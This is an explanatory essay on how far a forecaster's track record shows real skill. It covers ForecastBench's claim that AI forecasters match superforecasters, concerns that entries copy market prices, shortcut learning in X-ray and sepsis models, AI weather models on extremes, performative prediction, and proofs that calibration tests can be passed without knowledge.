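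His remedy is to run the developer's entire procedure, including the search for the best model, on artificial data with nothing to predict. If the procedure regularly finds skill there, its results on real data are weak evidence of skill. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, and a test on later data can also fail to detect real skill. When Nikolopoulos built a real pattern into the returns, the strongest version of the pattern was detected in every simulation if it followed any daily move of more than one standard deviation. If it followed only moves of more than three standard deviations, the detection rate fell to 6.5%, barely above the 5% expected by chance. As with the dam, a model that is useful only on rare occasions produces little evidence of its skill.

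Companies that build language-model forecasters give their systems snapshots of past data, change the instructions, and rerun the same questions to learn from the mistakes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026). This is a sensible way to improve a system, but an outsider who sees only the final backtest cannot tell how many versions came before it. A live test on new questions is therefore much better evidence.

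### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The best-known live test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Models cannot have seen the answers in training because the events have not happened yet, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half from data series, such as whether a share price will rise or a country will see more conflict than usual. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

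In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. The institute tested each system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

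None of these is below 0.05, so the test found no significant difference. That is weak evidence of parity, because a clearly worse forecaster would get the same result if the sample were small enough. To support a claim of parity, the institute would have to show that any difference is probably too small to matter.

The human sample is small and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, reports that 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data-series questions had resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecast was due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market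 had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, compared with −0.0220 for Cassi (lower is better).

Dominus also gives 95% intervals for both scores, which imply that Cassi's lead of 0.0047 has a margin of error of about 0.024. On market questions, Cassi could be better than the superforecasters by almost 0.03 or worse by about 0.02, and either amount is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market. More AI forecasts would not solve this, because even if we knew Cassi's accuracy exactly, the 57 human questions would only let us reliably detect a difference of about 0.024 or more.

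The evidence is better for the questions from data series. There are more of them, and in July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only these questions. AI systems could plausibly be ahead here, since the work is largely looking up a series and calculating how often it rises. However, 521 questions of this kind contain less information than 521 independent ones. Paleka and colleagues found that about half the questions in an earlier version of ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflict and followed two templates, so many of them concerned the same regions in the same months.

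The Forecasting Research Institute disclosed most of these weaknesses itself. It wrote that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment published the sharpest reply, *Not So Fast*, a week later. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. It objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with people measured only once, who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In its own service, superforecasters work in teams and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions, such as whether Lionel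 Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, are really about data.

Good Judgment is right that the human record is out of date, although we can't infer from this how a new comparison would turn out. Its point about teams is a reason not to extend the result to Good Judgment's own product. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark's human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one superforecaster in it. That makes the human score harder for a single model to beat, though less so for a system like Cassi's that also combines several forecasts.

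A good track record is also weaker evidence when many systems compete. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that with enough evaluations, one system will eventually pass the human mark by chance. Picking the best of a hundred trading strategies has the same problem, though the forecasting systems come from different companies.

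### Scores built on other people's forecasts

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before the forecast was due. An opaque model could therefore do well by using one very good feature, other people's opinions. Good Judgment noted that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment said it suspected that other entrants look up live prices when they submit, but it offered no direct evidence.

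Dominus calculated what copying would score. To turn an adjusted score into an index, the leaderboard adds the market's average squared error (0.0769 in August 2026) to get B, then computes (1 − √B) × 100. For the superforecasters, B is −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% gets about 50.

| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
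|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown to entrants, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The price on the day the forecast was due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts a great deal, but they would have done better still by copying it. The models had no search tools, so systems that can search would probably lose less accuracy without the price. Dominus had no comparison of outside entries' forecasts with and without the price.

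(These index values cannot be compared across dates. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market questions in the pool had become harder.)

Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as using the price that entrants were shown. The due-date price is newer and more accurate, so an entrant that copied the price it saw would count as slightly worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries did no better than copying the price shown, and 88% did no better than the newer price.

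Without the correction for the number of tests, Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out weeks before. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it had topped the same leaderboard, so its low p-value partly results from choosing the best of hundreds.

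A close match with the market does not prove that a forecaster copied it. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". A forecaster can reasonably use the price and still needs skill to improve on it.

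The distinction matters to someone who wants to use the forecaster. If a market exists for their question, they can read the price themselves and need the forecaster only for what it adds. If no market exists, as with most questions a company has about its own suppliers, the forecaster lacks the market price, which may have produced most of its score. An auditor with query access could remove or alter the price and see how much the forecast changes. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving every system the market price and scoring only its improvement on it. The adjusted score already does nearly that, and Dominus recommends drawing a line on the leaderboard at the score that copying the price would earn.

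Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market while the AI system matched it, and that the system's explanation for one forecast described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. This fits the suspicion about copying, but the Federal Reserve schedules only eight decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen. It was also a backtest, although the newspaper took steps to prevent leaks.

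### Where language-model forecasters stand

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. It scores a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Score of the AI team | 95% interval |
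|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which implies the last interval. The intervals for 2026 do not overlap with the one for the second quarter of 2025, so the AI team has clearly improved since then. We cannot tell from the record which side is ahead now. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually did better than every AI system. The AI systems also vary a lot in quality, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

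AI systems have done even better in open contests. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. A contest with hundreds of entrants favours bold forecasts on related questions, as in the hidden-coin example, so a win is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results".

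Trading profits can't come from just copying the market price, because a trader who always agrees with it has no reason to trade. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, the founder of one company claims that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The Hindustan Times puts the sum at $1.94 million and attributes it to one of Preseen's developers. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into that much. This would be strong evidence if someone had picked the account in advance, but the newspaper also ranks the return as the sixth best in Kalshi's history. Among several hundred thousand gamblers with no skill, we would expect a few to do as well by luck if they all kept betting to reach such a sum. The full list of trades would help separate skill from luck,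 since a profit from hundreds of small bets is harder to explain by luck than one from a dozen large bets.

All of these results concern short-term questions about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on such questions, which is somewhat more confident than the Metaculus results justify. It also reports, from conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, that about a year earlier the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. There is no track record yet for forecasts decades ahead.

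Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress in their forecasts. Some experts told the blog that these misses should count as one large miss, since all AI capabilities advance together. If they are right, the misses are much weaker evidence against the forecasters than the same number of independent misses would be, just as correct answers to 100 questions about one conclave are weak evidence in their favour.

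The Forecasting Research Institute had apparently published no results from its new superforecaster round by early December 2026. Good Judgment had already argued that the results of another one-off round would soon be out of date too, and called for an open competition in which both sides keep updating their forecasts. The new round also needs to be larger. If superforecasters' scores vary as much from question to question as they did in 2024, they would need to forecast about 330 market questions that resolve, compared with the 250 questions in a full ForecastBench round, to detect a difference of 0.01 between their score and an AI system's, even if the AI system's accuracy were known exactly.

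## Good records built on features that later fail

A forecaster's record shows only how it performed under the conditions at the time, even if the record is long, live and free of data leakage. Anyone who relies on it to judge future forecasts assumes that those conditions will stay the same and that the model's features will keep the same relationship to the outcome.

Let X be the input, Y the outcome and f(X) the forecast. The past score estimates the expected error E[(f(X) − Y)²] over the kinds of cases in the record. That error can change when the mix of cases changes. If a model's Brier score is 0.05 on easy cases and 0.25 on hard ones, it scores 0.09 overall when 80% of cases are easy and 0.21 when only 20% are, even though its forecasts for each case stay the same. The error can also change when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as it did for the river gauges after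 someone built a weir between them. Researchers call both changes distribution shift. They call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the available data but stops doing so when conditions change.

### Which conclusions a score supports

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) borrow a method from psychological testing, where researchers have long asked what they can conclude from an intelligence score. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and that people should state these and look for evidence on each. They distinguish five kinds of conclusion.

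| Kind of inference | Conclusion from a good score | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new cases from the same source | The test cases played no part in building the model, are a random sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on related problems and on data from elsewhere | Performance is stable across those problems and data, and other measures of accuracy agree |
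| Conceptualization | It is good at the task itself | The test problem, the cases and the measure represent the task |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | Researchers tried varied models on enough data and measured the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on its forecasts by a certain rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful side effects |

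Only the first conclusion follows from ordinary statistics. The philosophers illustrate the second with ImageNet, a test in which models name the object in a photograph. When Recht and others rebuilt the test in 2019 by the original method, models did about 11–14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Someone who only has to choose between two models can therefore accept a weaker record than someone who needs accurate probabilities. But rankings don't always carry over. The order of the 1,000 genetic formulas for eye pressure in one population did little to predict their order in another.

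A poor score also doesn't prove that an outcome is unpredictable, because the data may be inadequate. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The data covered only 4,242 families for 12,942 variables, and later interviews revealed causes that the survey had missed. For example, one girl did better at school than forecast because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that accuracy will probably be low with the data that researchers usually have.

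### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays also work at other hospitals. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

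A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The pooled AUC can be higher than both because it compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, across both hospitals. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of those pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia and an NIH patient who doesn't, and a network can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. If it ranked every pair from different hospitals by hospital alone, and kept its AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 on pairs from the same hospital, its pooled AUC would be 0.93, almost exactly the measured value. Ranking patients by hospital without the images gave 0.861.

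The network did about as well in Indiana as it had within Mount Sinai. The pooled score had been too high from the start, even though it came from patients who were not in the training data.

Zech and colleagues built five training sets to test whether differences between hospitals make a model more likely to use the shortcut. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients in the set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

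| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The Indiana column suggests that the network also became worse at finding pneumonia, but Indiana had only 39 cases, and the 95% intervals for its highest and lowest figures overlap.

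A separate network identified which hospital an image came from in over 99.9% of cases for the NIH and Mount Sinai. It detected metal markers that staff place in the corner of the picture, but these weren't necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source. Even within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

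Training and testing at a single hospital therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts, and conditions there can also change over time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the set used to develop it, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on another set that ran until January 2022.

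Testing at other hospitals can also miss this kind of failure. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube will do well in tests at any hospital. It would be useless in an emergency department, where the patient has no tube yet.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression formula simple enough for outsiders to read, but Epic kept its features secret.

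Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. Epic's own documents had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, 660 received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have made up for a doctor's delay in at most 183 cases.

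Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute says Epic based its definition on treatment and care. The score may have predicted Epic's outcome accurately but not the one doctors care about, which would be a failure of what Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization.

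The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can gain accuracy from the order without giving anyone an early warning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the poor results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

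In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and adjusts to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its figures were reasonably close to the test results.

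The results still varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. With alerts set to catch that share of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, depending on the site. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using their scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

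### AI weather models and unprecedented extremes

Weather researchers can test what happens outside the training data more directly, because they can remove past storms and train the model again. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one. The researchers trained five versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One was trained without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others lacked them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

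According to the study's 2024 preprint, all versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an average score would not have revealed that one had never trained on a strong storm. That version could not forecast Category 5 storms. Versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean could still forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently by using what they had learned from the other oceans.

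Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, call this transfer between regions translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker events. They looked for it in forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over the area around the city, up to 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, and the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast over 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, had the timing right but stayed below 33 mm. (The European Centre's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.)

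The researchers suspected that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere. To test this, they trained it further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm of rain. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, while its accuracy on global weather barely changed. This is good evidence that the model uses storms from other regions, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate, because the altered data also taught it that powerful storms bring at most 30 mm. Removing those storms and retraining from scratch would be a fairer test, but the researchers considered it too expensive for this model.

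GraphCast had trouble forecasting the heaviest rainfall. For five storms that brought 90–100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30–60 mm, although it had trained on similar storms with up to 126 mm. The researchers attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on a much larger set of events. They collected readings from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and calendar month. The 2020 set contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points. Most of the AI models beat HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based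 model, on ordinary weather, but HRES beat all of them on the records at almost every forecast range.

The AI models underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record, as if the old record were a soft limit on the forecast. The models also tended to err on the same events, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

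Choosing cases by what happened could favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, so the researchers repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast broke the record, whatever happened afterwards. HRES still did better. Its lead was largest at short range, which counts against another possible explanation, averaging. Training these AI models to minimise squared error encourages them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme one, but this should matter most many days ahead, when the outcomes are most uncertain.

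Newer AI models have done well on tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. The two ready for operational use improved on the European Centre's ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally.

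Jamaica Gleaner's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026) argues that intensity forecasts need much more detailed data than global datasets usually provide. WeatherNext Cyclones made its gains with inputs far coarser than those of regional models, which suggests that such detail isn't strictly necessary. However, its training data included strong cyclones, so its success doesn't contradict the experiment that removed them.

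The best evidence of a model going beyond its training range comes from *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which presents StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms to supplement short rainfall records. Its developers withheld the most severe storms from training, then gave the model the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations. Many were longer and more intense than any storm in the training data. But the developers had also instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, and a forecasting model would have to predict one without that instruction.

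An auditor of a weather model can therefore check whether the training data contain an equally strong event of the same type anywhere in the world. If they do, the model could plausibly forecast such an event correctly in a new place. Otherwise, its track record provides little evidence of what it will forecast.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Unlike a cyclone's course, a patient's outcome can depend on how people act on the forecast. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have failed for this reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project behind the model, which began in the 1990s with data on 14,199 patients, to help decide who needed a hospital bed and who could recover at home. A neural network predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

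The researchers discovered the problem through another model, which was trained on the same data and produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death, which reflected the more intensive treatment these patients received. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, worried about what else it had learned, and decided not to use it on patients. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those patients had received the same care. The forecast would have become inaccurate if hospitals had used it to send people with asthma home.

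Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues state this problem in general terms in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their theory, the distribution of cases, D(θ), depends on the parameters θ of the model in use, whereas the usual theory treats the distribution as fixed. A model's performative risk is its expected error on the cases that result from its own use.

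Acting on a correct warning can make it look false. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of developing sepsis, and a model correctly forecasts 60% for all of them. The hospital treats anyone with a forecast of 30% or more, and the treatment prevents three quarters of cases. As a result, 15 patients fall ill instead of 60, and 85 of the 100 alerts look like false alarms. In 45 of those 85 cases, the alert was right and the treatment worked, but the record doesn't show which ones. The model's Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33 because the treatment prevented cases the model had correctly forecast.

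If the hospital now retrains the model on the new data, the model will forecast 15% for such patients. That is below the threshold, so none of them get treated and the illness rate returns to 60%. No single forecast can be right here, because any forecast of 30% or more leads to a rate of 15%, and any lower one leads to a rate of 60%.

The result is less erratic if doctors respond gradually. Suppose they give more treatment when the forecast p is higher, so that the share of patients who fall ill is 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% then leads to a rate of 30%. Retraining on that gives a forecast of 30%, which leads to a rate of 45%, and further retraining gives 37.5% and moves towards 40%, where the forecast and the rate agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, since retraining no longer changes it. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model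 if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

A stable forecast doesn't always have the best Brier score. The score discourages forecasters from misstating their probabilities only if the true chance doesn't depend on the forecast. In this example, a forecast of 42.5% scores better than one of 40% (0.2388 against 0.2400), because the slight exaggeration makes the outcome a little more predictable. A forecast of 100% would be best for the patients, because it would lead to the most treatment and leave only 10% of them ill, but its Brier score would be much worse, at 0.90.

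Acting on a forecast can also make a false alarm look correct. In the test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may be counted as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

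Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients stays as good as before or improves. They use radiotherapy as an illustration, and invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. All receive radiotherapy, and 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive. A model learns to forecast survival from the growth rate, with an AUC of 0.65. Doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor forecast, to spare them the burden of treatment. But radiotherapy was helping the patients with fast-growing tumours, and without it only 10 in 100 survive, so thirty more people die while the model's AUC rises to 0.81.

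Checking calibration would reveal the change in this case, since the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which 10% survive. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it forecasts, though it might still have spared some patients a treatment that would not have helped them. To find out whether using a model helps, a hospital could randomly choose which doctors see the forecasts and compare how their patients fare.

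## Passing a forecasting test without knowledge

Suppose an auditor tests a rain forecaster by checking whether its average forecast matches the share of rainy days. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how to pass without knowing anything about the weather. The forecaster forecasts a 50% chance of rain on the first day. After that, it forecasts 100% whenever its past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high.

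This amounts to repeating yesterday's weather. If it rains on the first day, the forecasts add up to half a day less than the number of rainy days, so the next forecast is 100%. If it rains again, the gap stays the same. If it doesn't, the forecasts add up to half a day too much, and the next one is 0%. The gap is never more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days. The forecaster passes even if rainy and dry days alternate, which makes every forecast after the first completely wrong.

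A stricter test would catch this forecaster. But economists and statisticians have found that no test of the kind auditors normally use can catch every forecaster that knows only how the auditor will test it.

### Calibration on every sequence

Calibration is a stricter test because it checks each probability the forecaster gives against how often it rained on the days given that probability. Repeating yesterday's weather would fail if rainy and dry days alternated, because it would never rain on the days given a 100% chance. Every fixed rule fails for some sequence of weather. If it rains whenever the rule gives less than 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

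Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. Their procedure draws each forecast at random, with odds that depend on past forecasts and outcomes, and its forecasts become calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes. Each outcome may depend on the procedure and on all earlier forecasts, but not on the current draw, so the guarantee doesn't cover forecasts that change their own outcomes, such as sepsis alerts. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, the paper took seven years to appear, and many journals rejected it without review because their editors thought the result could not be true.

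### What counts as a test

In the general result, a theory is a rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that takes a theory and the observed outcomes and either passes or rejects the theory.

The auditor wants the test to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If the outcomes follow some distribution P and the forecaster announces P, the chance of rejection should be at most a small number ε. This has to hold for every P, because the auditor doesn't know which one is true.

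A test is manipulable if a forecaster can choose odds without any knowledge of the outcomes, use them to draw a theory at random, and be almost as sure of passing as someone who knows P. The forecaster must be this likely to pass on every sequence of outcomes. The only chance involved is in the draw, so the forecaster doesn't need any beliefs about the weather.

A one-day test shows why the draw has to be random. Suppose the auditor passes forecasts of 50% or more if it rains, and passes forecasts below 50% if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows the true chance of rain passes at least half the time. Any fixed forecast fails under one of the two outcomes, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 0% and 100% passes half the time whether it rains or not.

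### The minimax proof

The same thing happens with any test that ends after a fixed number of days, n. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, conventionally called Nature, who chooses the outcomes. Nature picks a distribution P over the 2ⁿ possible sequences, and the forecaster picks a lottery ζ over theories. The forecaster tries to pass, and Nature tries to prevent it. The chance of passing is

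V(P, ζ) = Σ P(s) × (chance that ζ draws a theory that passes on s)

where the sum runs over all sequences s.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows P. It can then announce P and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the auditor designed the test to pass a knowledgeable forecaster. So the forecaster has a good reply to every distribution Nature could choose.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 makes it possible to reverse the order. If a player in such a game can secure a certain payoff against each of the opponent's strategies when it knows which one the opponent will use, it also has a single randomised strategy that secures that payoff against all of them. So there is one lottery, ζ*, for which V(P, ζ*) is at least 1 − ε − δ whatever P is, where δ can be as small as we like. (The δ is there because the forecaster has infinitely many theories to choose from.)

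Nature could also put all its probability on a single sequence s, in which case V is the probability that ζ* passes on s. For every sequence, the lottery therefore passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, and the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about P.

Reversing the order like this is usually a fallacy. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The reversal works here under several conditions:

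- The forecaster knows the test and can randomise, and Nature cannot see the draw before choosing the outcomes.
- V is a weighted average in both P and ζ, and it changes continuously with P. A fixed deadline guarantees continuity.
- The set of distributions that the test has to accommodate is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members, and compact, which roughly means that it also includes their limits.

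Without a deadline, the reversal can fail. Consider a game where the higher whole number wins. A player who knows how likely the opponent is to pick each number can choose one that almost certainly wins, but no single strategy almost certainly wins against every opponent.

Hart's proof for calibration is a special case. If the forecaster knows Nature's strategy, it can announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to one of ten values. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 percentage points, and after 1,000 days chance variation adds at most another 5 on average. By the minimax theorem, some randomised strategy therefore keeps the expected error within 10 points over 1,000 days, whatever the weather. The proof requires N³ days to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N, so a 5-point limit would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

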